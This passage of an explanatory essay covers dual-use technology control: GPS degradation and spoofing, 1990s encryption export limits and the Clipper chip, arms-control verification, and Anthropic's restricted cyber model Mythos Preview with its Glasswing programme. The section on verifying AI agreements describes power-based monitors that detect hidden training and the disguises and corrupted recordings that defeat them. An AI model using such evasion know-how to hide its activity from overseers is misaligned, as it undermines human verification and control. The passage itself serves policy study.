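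Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defence, told reporters that the government had refused to turn the error off until it had another way to deny the signal to an enemy. The new method blocked GPS within a region, and its last convincing test took place around February 2000. *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) notes that the old method could not target a region, because it degraded the signal everywhere. Money would not explain how regional denial worked, but said that blocking GPS in the Balkans, for instance, would not affect users in Berlin or Athens. The National Research Council had recommended jamming the civilian frequency while American forces used an encrypted signal on another.

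The error disappeared just after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* compares readings from a station in Erlanger, Kentucky, before and after the change. On 1 May, 95% of the measured positions fell within a radius of 45.0 metres, and on 3 May within 6.3 metres. For a rescue team, this would have reduced the search area from about 6,400 square metres to about 125.

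In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to add the error, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on its GPS website. A 2016 notice in the Federal Register lists the end of Selective Availability among the reasons why transport users had not adopted the correction network more widely, and the Department of Transportation's *Nationwide Differential Global Positioning System (NDGPS) Program* records the plan to close the network's last stations by 2020.

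Selective Availability lasted about nine years, not counting the Gulf War. The policy gave the Pentagon time to develop regional denial, and may have kept some accuracy from enemies who had not learned to use differential correction. It also helped persuade other governments not to depend on a signal that a foreign military could alter. The National Research Council had hoped that ending the policy might forestall rival systems, but Europe and China built theirs anyway. A phone can now use American, Russian, European and Chinese satellites, so degrading GPS alone would no longer achieve much.

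### Jamming, false signals and drones

Regional denial has also spread beyond the country that adopted it. Satellite signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to make a receiver report a false position (spoofing). EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites a regional safety report by the UN's civil aviation agency, which counted 36,253 cases of interference with flights between January 2023 and September 2024. Jamming reports rose by 58% and spoofing reports by 375%. A separate working group estimated that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofing in one month of 2024.

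Ships are affected too. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, 2026) examined the positions that more than 367,000 vessels broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025, looking for places where many ships at once appeared to move in physically impossible ways. They found 31 places where this persisted, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing, in patterns that matched regional conflicts and sanctions. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) links spoofing to the grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia near Jeddah in May 2025. RNTF campaigns for backups to GPS, so it has an interest in emphasizing the danger, but a ship that steers by a false position can run aground. In November 2026 the US government's audit office found that the FAA needed to do more to protect aviation from spoofing and jamming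 (GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*).

Cheap guided weapons have also become common. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities and power stations with long-range drones based on the Iranian Shahed, which find fixed targets partly by satellite navigation. Ukraine sends many of them off course with false signals, and Russia has responded by fitting antennas that filter out signals from the ground. Both armies also fly small drones that a pilot steers by video through a long optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot affect. Jamming still protects people, but it often disrupts civilian navigation nearby, and attackers keep finding ways around it.

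### Short keys for export

The US government could degrade GPS by sending a command to its own satellites. It had no such control over encryption software, which anyone with a computer and enough knowledge of mathematics can write. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number written in binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

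For most of the Cold War, armies and diplomats were the main customers for strong encryption, and American law treated it as a munition. By the early 1990s banks and software companies wanted it too. From 1992 the government let companies export ordinary software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Americans could use keys of any length, so Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad.

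A 128-bit key is about three times as long as a 40-bit key but vastly harder to guess:

$$2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}, \qquad 2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}.$$

A computer that tests a billion keys a second would try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes. A billion such computers together would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

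Even the computers of the 1990s could break a 40-bit key within days or hours. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to break a 40-bit Netscape key in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The government had wanted encryption that spies could break but criminals could not, and no fixed key length meets both conditions for long. If computing power doubles every two years, attackers can break a key one bit longer every two years at the same cost.

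Strong encryption also reached foreigners despite the rules. Companies outside the United States sold it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Because the rules did not restrict printed books, MIT Press published the program's code as a book in 1995, and volunteers later scanned a newer version's printed code in Europe.

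### The Clipper chip

Export rules did not restrict encryption inside the United States, where the police worried about losing the ability to wiretap. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed Clipper, a telephone chip that would give callers strong encryption but also give the government a way to decrypt their calls. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed it, with 80-bit keys and a secret encryption method. Each chip had its own built-in key. The government would split a copy of this key in two and give the halves to separate agencies, which would hand them over if investigators had legal authority for a wiretap. At the start of each call, the chip sent a block of data from which investigators with both halves could recover the key to that conversation.

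Clipper was ingenious, but almost nobody wanted it. Callers had to trust the government with their keys and rely on an encryption method that outside experts could not examine. Foreign buyers had even less reason to want a phone that American agencies could listen to. The scheme was also voluntary, because a ban on other encryption would have met fierce opposition, so criminals who knew about the chip could use something else. In a 1994 poll for *Time* and CNN, 80% of Americans opposed it. AT&T made telephones with the chip, but the government was the main customer.

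In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a technical flaw too. Receiving chips checked that the block of data was genuine with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average, and then use the strong encryption while sending investigators a useless block. That was too slow for most phone calls, though it might have suited email or stored files. Clipper would probably have failed anyway, because people were already refusing to buy it. But the flaw showed that even the NSA could make mistakes when designing a system with built-in access for investigators.

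### What the export limits bought

The government first let companies export 56-bit encryption if they worked on ways to recover keys for the authorities. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals because of the rules. In 1999 an appeals court ruled that the controls on publishing encryption code violated free speech, though it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000, four months before it stopped degrading GPS, the administration let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a one-time review.

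The public could get round both restrictions, and ordinary commerce gave people a strong reason to do so. Getting round the GPS error still took a network of radio stations, while anyone could copy an encryption program at almost no cost. The government also had a replacement ready for Selective Availability, but nothing as reliable to replace its controls on encryption. Intelligence agencies turned more to hacking, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described a secret NSA programme to weaken commercial products and standards.

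The export limits probably kept a good deal of foreign traffic readable through the 1990s. Outsiders cannot judge how valuable that was because the intelligence is secret. The limits also made Americans less secure, because they gave companies a reason to leave strong encryption out of their products rather than maintain two versions.

### Weak settings that outlived the law

Some of the harm appeared fifteen years after the rules changed. When a browser connects to a website, the browser and the server first agree on an encryption method. In 2015, many web servers still accepted the old export methods, usually because nobody had removed them.

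In March 2015 researchers announced an attack they called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a public Wi-Fi point, could alter the browser's opening message so that it requested export-grade encryption. The server then replied with a 512-bit public key, which is weak because public keys have a mathematical structure that makes them easier to attack than ordinary keys of the same length. The browser should have refused this weak key, which it hadn't requested, but a bug made several popular browsers accept it. The attacker could break the key with about $100 of rented computing, and many servers used the same key for long periods, so one break exposed many connections. About a quarter of secure web servers, including the one for the NSA's public website, were vulnerable at the time of the announcement.

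Two months later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a related attack in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. They called it Logjam, which exploited export-grade settings in another common method of agreeing on keys, and 8.4% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable. Rules meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners in the 1990s had put Americans at risk in 2015, though there is no public evidence that criminals used either attack widely, and software companies soon fixed the browsers.

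### What investigators have lost

The police have a serious case for wanting access to encrypted messages and phones. For most of the telephone age, a judge who approved a wiretap could expect the phone company to carry it out. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the receiver hold the keys, so a messaging company cannot hand over the contents. Modern phones also encrypt the data stored on them. In 2015, police in Louisiana investigating the murder of Brittney Mills, who was eight months pregnant, could not unlock her iPhone, on which her family said she had kept a diary. The Manhattan district attorney reported in 2016 that his office had more than 400 Apple devices it could not unlock, some of them from homicide and sexual abuse cases.

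The loss may be largest in child abuse cases. Companies that can read messages search them for known abuse images and report what they find. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects these reports in the United States, counted about 7 million fewer incidents in 2024 than in 2023, and linked much of the fall to Meta's introduction of end-to-end encryption. More abuse may now go undetected, so the fall in reports doesn't show that abuse has declined. Many reports, however, never lead to an investigation.

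Other figures are less reliable. The FBI said for months that it had failed to open about 7,800 devices in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Investigators reported encryption in only 13 of the 4,148 wiretaps that American courts authorised in 2015, and failed to read it in 11 of those. These counts understate the problem, because investigators seldom seek a wiretap they know will fail.

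Investigators also have other methods. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would help unlock an attacker's iPhone. The FBI dropped the case when an outside firm opened the phone. In 2020 French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with organised criminals, which had led to more than 6,500 arrests by 2023, according to Europol. But hacking is expensive, and a county police force with one locked phone may not be able to afford it.

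### The case against a special way in

In July 2015 fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze, published *Keys Under Doormats*. They took the police's needs seriously but argued that guaranteed access would make everyone less safe, for three reasons. Many modern systems discard each key after use so that a thief who steals a key later cannot read old messages, and guaranteed access would mean giving up that protection. Adding access would also make software more complicated, and so mistakes more likely. And whoever stored the access keys would become an attractive target for spies and criminals. They also asked which governments would get access, since a company that opened messages for Britain or the United States would find it hard to refuse China.

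The third reason has the best evidence. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions of Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into several US telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. That December, American security agencies advised people at high risk of attack to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the FBI had spent a decade warning about.

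Supporters of access answer that companies already guard some very valuable keys. Apple, for example, has a key that phones use to recognise genuine software updates, and nobody is known to have stolen it. Critics reply that Apple uses that key rarely and under tight control, whereas access keys would have to serve thousands of police requests from many countries. The answer may also depend on what the police want to open. A working group of former officials and encryption experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment suggested in 2019 that a compromise was more promising for locked phones than for messages in transit, because the police must first physically have the phone.

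Careful criminals could still install encryption without a backdoor, but many criminals are not careful and use whatever their phones provide. Requiring a backdoor can therefore still help police solve crimes, though everyone who relies on the weaker product bears the risk.

### Apple, Britain and the European Union

Apple offers an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, that applies end-to-end encryption to most of what users store in its iCloud service, including backups of their phones. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to this data, reportedly for users anywhere in the world. The law forbade Apple to discuss the order, but the *Washington Post* revealed it in February. Apple did not build a way into the encrypted data, but it then stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said existing users there would have to turn it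 off.

British users thus got a weaker product than people elsewhere. Their iMessage conversations remain end-to-end encrypted, but Apple holds the keys to their ordinary backups and can hand those backups over under a warrant. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. That October the press reported a new order, issued in September, that covered only British users. This limit eased the dispute with Washington but did not resolve the technical objection, because a way into British users' data would still have to work in software that Apple sells everywhere.

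The European Union has argued since 2022 over a proposal to make messaging services search for child abuse material. On an end-to-end encrypted service, the search would have to happen on the user's phone before the message was encrypted. Supporters point out that this leaves the encryption intact. Critics object that it inspects everybody's messages, whether or not they are suspected of a crime, and that a government could later add other material to the search list. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. Denmark tried to get agreement on compulsory scanning in 2025, but Germany refused to support it. In November the member states settled on a version that lets companies continue scanning voluntarily.

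The European Commission still wants the police to have lawful access to encrypted data. In June 2025 it scheduled a technical roadmap on encryption for 2026, to look for ways of providing that access without weakening security. It also wants Europol to have better means of breaking encryption from 2030. The Europol plan would leave everyone with the same encryption and give the police better tools for attacking it, which is closer to what the Pentagon did when it replaced Selective Availability with jamming.

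## What made agreements possible across 24 military technologies

Governments agreed on inspectors for nuclear and chemical plants but not for biological ones, and three cases are too few to show why. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe therefore compared every technology that countries have used as a weapon, or to carry one, in the modern era. They point out that nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, yet countries have agreed to limit many weapons related to civilian technologies. They argue that the chance of agreement depends on how the two kinds of use overlap.

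### Catching cheats without giving away secrets

Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by whether the civilian and military versions of a technology differ in appearance, development and deployment, and by how long it takes to convert one into the other. Battleships score high because they have heavy guns and armour that cargo ships lack. Many military drones score low because they look just like civilian ones.

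Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and how much each extra unit costs, since cheap technologies spread further. Aircraft score high, while nuclear technology scores low because it is expensive and has few uses beyond generating electricity and deterring enemies. Some technologies score differently for military and civilian use. Armies use armoured vehicles everywhere, for example, but few civilians need one.

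Both properties affect inspection. If civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look closely to detect cheating. If the technology is in wide use, a close look also reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. An inspector checking a civilian drone factory for hidden armed drones might learn how the company designs its power systems and which factories to bomb in a war.

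Combining the two properties gives four groups. The table shows the prediction for each group, how many of the study's episodes fall into it, and how many of those episodes produced an agreement.

| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | Best prospects, with few obstacles (2 episodes, 2 agreements) | Modest prospects: countries need close inspection but can tolerate it (6 episodes, 3 agreements) |
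| Wide use | Modest prospects: inspection is risky, but countries need little of it (16 episodes, 16 agreements) | Worst prospects, a "dead zone" where countries need close inspection but cannot tolerate it (5 episodes, 1 agreement) |

The study covers 24 technologies. It counts five of them twice because they changed so much over time, which makes 29 episodes. For each episode, Vaynman and Volpe wrote a case study, scored the two properties, and looked at what countries agreed to and what obstacles negotiators discussed. They concluded that 23 episodes strongly supported their theory, one supported it moderately, and five neither supported nor contradicted it.

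Most of the agreements concern conventional weapons that are in wide use but easy to recognise. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the great powers' warships without inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. When countries did need inspectors, they restricted where the inspectors could go or how long they could stay. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked that no truck left with a banned SS-20 (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). By watching the gate, they learned what they needed to know but saw less than they would have on a tour of the production lines.

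The military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but countries could accept close inspection because it revealed little about the rest of their armed forces. Cyber weapons and recent drones are in the "dead zone", where uses are also hard to tell apart but inspection would reveal much more. Countries have considered limits on both and agreed on none. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

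### Rockets and satellites

Rockets became easier to limit by agreement as they developed. The Soviet rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 was a modified long-range missile, and for years the Soviet and American space programmes each shared much of their equipment with their own country's armed forces. By 1962 American analysts had identified the main Soviet launch sites but had trouble telling civilian activity from military. When the Americans proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, they wanted to inspect space-launch sites as well as missile bases. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

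Over the next few years the two kinds of rocket diverged. Space rockets grew larger to lift heavier loads and still took off from well-known sites above ground, while military missiles went into hardened underground silos. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union signed limits on long-range missiles in 1972 and 1979. The silos were meant to protect missiles from attack, and they helped arms control only by accident.

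Historians have other explanations for these agreements: the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, their arsenals had become roughly equal, and spy satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the first two made an agreement more attractive, but argue that they don't explain why the Americans could do without inspectors. Better satellites might explain it, but in the 1971 estimate, intelligence analysts emphasised the growing physical differences between the rockets.

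In space, by contrast, military and civilian technology became harder to tell apart. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and military ones looked different from scientific ones. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials expected to recognise a violation themselves. But during the 1970s, civilian spaceflight turned to space stations and the planned Space Shuttle, which could approach and dock with other craft for many purposes. A craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it. Satellites also became essential to ordinary military operations and much of the economy, so inspecting them would have revealed far more.

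The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted that it was a civilian vehicle but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because the ability to attack satellites was "inherent in some systems developed for other missions". It added that the disclosures involved in inspection could pose an unacceptable risk.

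In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited long-range nuclear missiles, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were getting nowhere, so bad relations alone cannot explain why those talks failed. The 1980s provide weaker evidence that the difficulty of verification prevented a ban. Verification was difficult, and this gave the United States a convenient reason to refuse a ban, but it had other reasons too, because it was developing its own anti-satellite missile and planning defences in space.

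### How far the results can be trusted

The results are clearer for distinguishability than for integration. Countries reached agreements in all 18 episodes where civilian and military uses were easy to tell apart, though in three of these the victors of a war imposed the limits on the losers. They reached agreements in only 4 of the 11 episodes where the uses were hard to tell apart. Those 4 agreements came from 3 of the 6 episodes involving narrow technologies and 1 of the 5 involving widely used ones.

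That last difference depends on how chemistry is classified. Chemistry and modern biology have identical scores in the study: military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, military use is narrow, and civilian use is wide. But Vaynman and Volpe put chemistry with the narrow technologies and biology in the dead zone. If chemistry were moved to the dead zone, the narrow technologies would have agreements in 2 of 5 episodes and the dead zone in 2 of 6, which is almost no difference. The dead zone would also contain the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though its inspections are the kind that countries should reject there, according to the theory.

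The scoring relied on the judgement of people who had proposed the theory and knew how each case turned out. They used a written codebook, which helps, but they count motor vehicles as strong support for the dead zone even though their results mention no attempt to limit them. They treat early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, which also have no agreements, as neutral because other factors made arms control unattractive. Motor vehicles might well be neutral too.

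Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that are neither weapons nor carriers of weapons, such as microprocessors, electricity and cryptology. They say most of these would have scored as widely used, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and that no international agreements limit them. Including them would have seemed to strengthen the theory, but they thought this would be misleading because countries had little to gain from limiting such technologies. The choice was fair, but it means the study has little direct evidence about general-purpose technologies.

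The study measures whether countries reached agreements, not whether the agreements prevented harm. The naval treaties lapsed at the end of 1936, and within five years Japan was at war with Britain and the United States. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. The study also doesn't count restraint without a treaty, such as the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons.

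Favourable properties also do not guarantee that an agreement will last. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight. Missile silos are no harder to recognise than they were in 1972, but the two governments now want an agreement less.

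### Where AI falls in the table

Vaynman and Volpe placed AI in the dead zone at the end of their 2023 article. They expected military AI to look much like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code. Inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings, and governments would refuse because their other weapons or their companies' products might use the same methods. They suggested regulating how countries use AI instead of what they possess, but then others could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

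Applying Vaynman and Volpe's findings to AI is an extrapolation, because their study excluded enabling technologies, which improve many other systems, and they call AI one of these. Still, their reasoning about secrets seems to apply especially strongly to AI, since a copied model is useful immediately.

They were a little more hopeful in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. They proposed that leading countries and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware or safety protocols. Companies might join to win government customers or keep access to valuable markets. Civilian and military versions of a technology can become distinct, as they did with rockets. But armies put missiles in silos for their own protection, whereas a marker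 on military AI would mainly help other countries. A government could hide a weapon by leaving the marker off, so somebody would still have to inspect the unmarked systems.

### Whether data centres make inspection easier

Training the largest AI models also requires buildings full of specialised chips, with large supplies of power and cooling, and these buildings are easier to see than code. The research organisation Epoch AI finds them using satellite images, permits and company statements, though sites using less than 100 megawatts are harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on public data-centre lists, which vary in accuracy.

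Data centres are easy to observe, but their military uses are hard to distinguish from their civilian ones, in Vaynman and Volpe's sense. Epoch AI notes that the same site may be used to experiment with models, train them and serve customers. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

Negotiators could respond by basing an agreement on a different distinction. Daley considers one in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain amount of computing, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then have to tell training from use, rather than civilian AI from military AI. Recent experiments suggest that they might manage this by measuring electricity.

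*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains how training can be distinguished from other AI work by its power use. During training, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a fairly regular rhythm. A model answering users' requests produces no such rhythm. In simulations, the paper's method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so inspectors checking every period would get about three false alarms a day at each site. The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, training a model equally well with this disguise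 took 93–267% more computing.

Nobody has yet confirmed those figures in a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm. Measurements on real hardware so far come from single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia chip and distinguished AI training, AI use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They had less success with one of the four ways they tried to disguise the work until they added another test.

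In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a monitor that flagged anything that looked different from a recording of the operator's declared work, so it needed no examples of forbidden work. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without giving any sign that it has failed.

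In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six sources of evidence for checking compliance: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They think a cheat could probably get around the technical measures until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their value depends on how loyal the staff are and how well they lie. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

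Inspection would still expose secrets. Daley warns that even limited records could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power or how often a laboratory runs experiments. Better analysis would help inspectors catch cheats, but it would also help them infer things they were not supposed to learn. Governments would then have to make a political decision about how much uncertainty to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

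Countries could reduce the exposure by changing where they put their computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building data centres only for AI and keeping them away from sensitive military sites. It rates the first step as highly feasible within one or two years. With both steps, other computing would not distort the power readings, and inspectors would see less of the armed forces. Silos had a similar effect for missiles, though by accident. This separation would be harder for a government that wants AI throughout its armed forces, since some computers would have to be near the people using them.

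However, the distinction between training and use may not last. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that most of the time in this kind of training goes to generating the attempts, which is much the same work as answering users. Models can also become more capable without a new training run, by doing more computing while they answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) therefore warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

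Governments could also monitor use. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that commercial AI services already have many of the necessary tools, but that these tools work less well against capable opponents who refuse to cooperate or when people run models on their own machines.

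## Giving an AI that finds software flaws to defenders first

An AI developer that expects others to release a similar model soon can still decide who benefits until then. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

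### Why both sides want the same skill

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended. Anyone who wants to repair or exploit the mistake has to find it first. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" for this reason.

Once a flaw is found, a defender writes a patch, which corrects the code, while an attacker writes an exploit, which takes advantage of the flaw. Defenders also use exploits, because a working one proves that a suspected flaw is real, so an AI that could write only patches would be less useful to them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that this kind of proof is partly why Mythos Preview raised few false alarms.

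Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them on writing exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was much less sure that the model had improved as much at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and the same spending on older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

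If older models could find most of the flaws, restricting the new one mainly kept attackers from using a model that was unusually good at writing exploits. Defenders outside the programme could still search their own code with models already on the market.

### Why Anthropic chose about 50 partners

In its first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic explained that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and that it expected many companies to build similar models soon. Keeping the model from everyone would therefore have left defenders no better prepared when those models arrived.

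The first partners included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). A company that repairs a flaw in an operating system protects everyone who installs the update, so a few partners could help billions of people who never use the model themselves.

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of these could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. At the time, Glasswing had about 200 members. In August Anthropic offered business customers more limited access, letting them have Mythos 5,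 the model's successor, scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model their own instructions, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

### Far more flaws found than fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

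Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone may read and reuse the code in such projects, and volunteers often maintain it. The model reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
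| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model's estimates held up fairly well, since 91% of the flaws that experts checked were real and 62% were serious. If the unchecked ones were similar, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. (The 530 reports include some unchecked flaws, because certain maintainers asked to receive everything at once.)

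Only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported were patched. The company gave three reasons. By convention, finders keep a flaw secret for 90 days to give maintainers time to fix it, and much of that time remained. Some maintainers publish fixes without announcing them, so the count was probably too low. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

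The first reason implied that many more patches would follow by the autumn. The number of discoveries did grow. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that scans of open-source code had added 5,500 by October. Of all these flaws, more than 33,000 were serious. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey. But these are totals of discoveries, and a flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) admitted that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

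*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a count by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, of the fixes that Anthropic had made public. By 2 November Anthropic had found 37,966 suspected flaws and listed 7,349 of them in a public register. After Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn entries, 5,276 remained, of which maintainers had fixed 217, or about 4%. Since September the register had gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes.

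Garrity's count leaves out repairs that partners made to their own products, so it understates what Glasswing achieved. Companies can repair their own code quickly. In three weeks that spring, business customers used an older Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Volunteers have to fit repairs around their jobs, and some of the reports waste their time. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports through Glasswing and had examined 34 by early November. Of those, 19 described no flaw and six described minor ones.

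Anthropic had said from the start that people's time was the bottleneck, yet its largest contribution was free use of AI. It had also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August it added $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and in October it began letting maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves.

### How the UK measured the lag of open models

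Defenders lose their head start when attackers get a comparable model, and open-weight models are the easiest to get. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It based this estimate on two kinds of test.

One had 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and finding flaws. A technical person who knew little about security could attempt 18 of them, while eight required an expert with at least ten years' experience. AISI gave each model five attempts at every task, then compared each open model's release date with that of a closed model that had a similar success rate. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a Claude model released five months earlier.

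The other test used simulated company networks. An attack on one of them has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gave this result less weight because it had only a few networks. It also couldn't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long project going.

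Open models were cheaper too. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford many attempts may settle for a model that is a few months behind.

The simulated networks had no defensive software and nobody watching for intruders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were older than Mythos Preview, so the test couldn't show how soon an open model would catch up with Mythos Preview.

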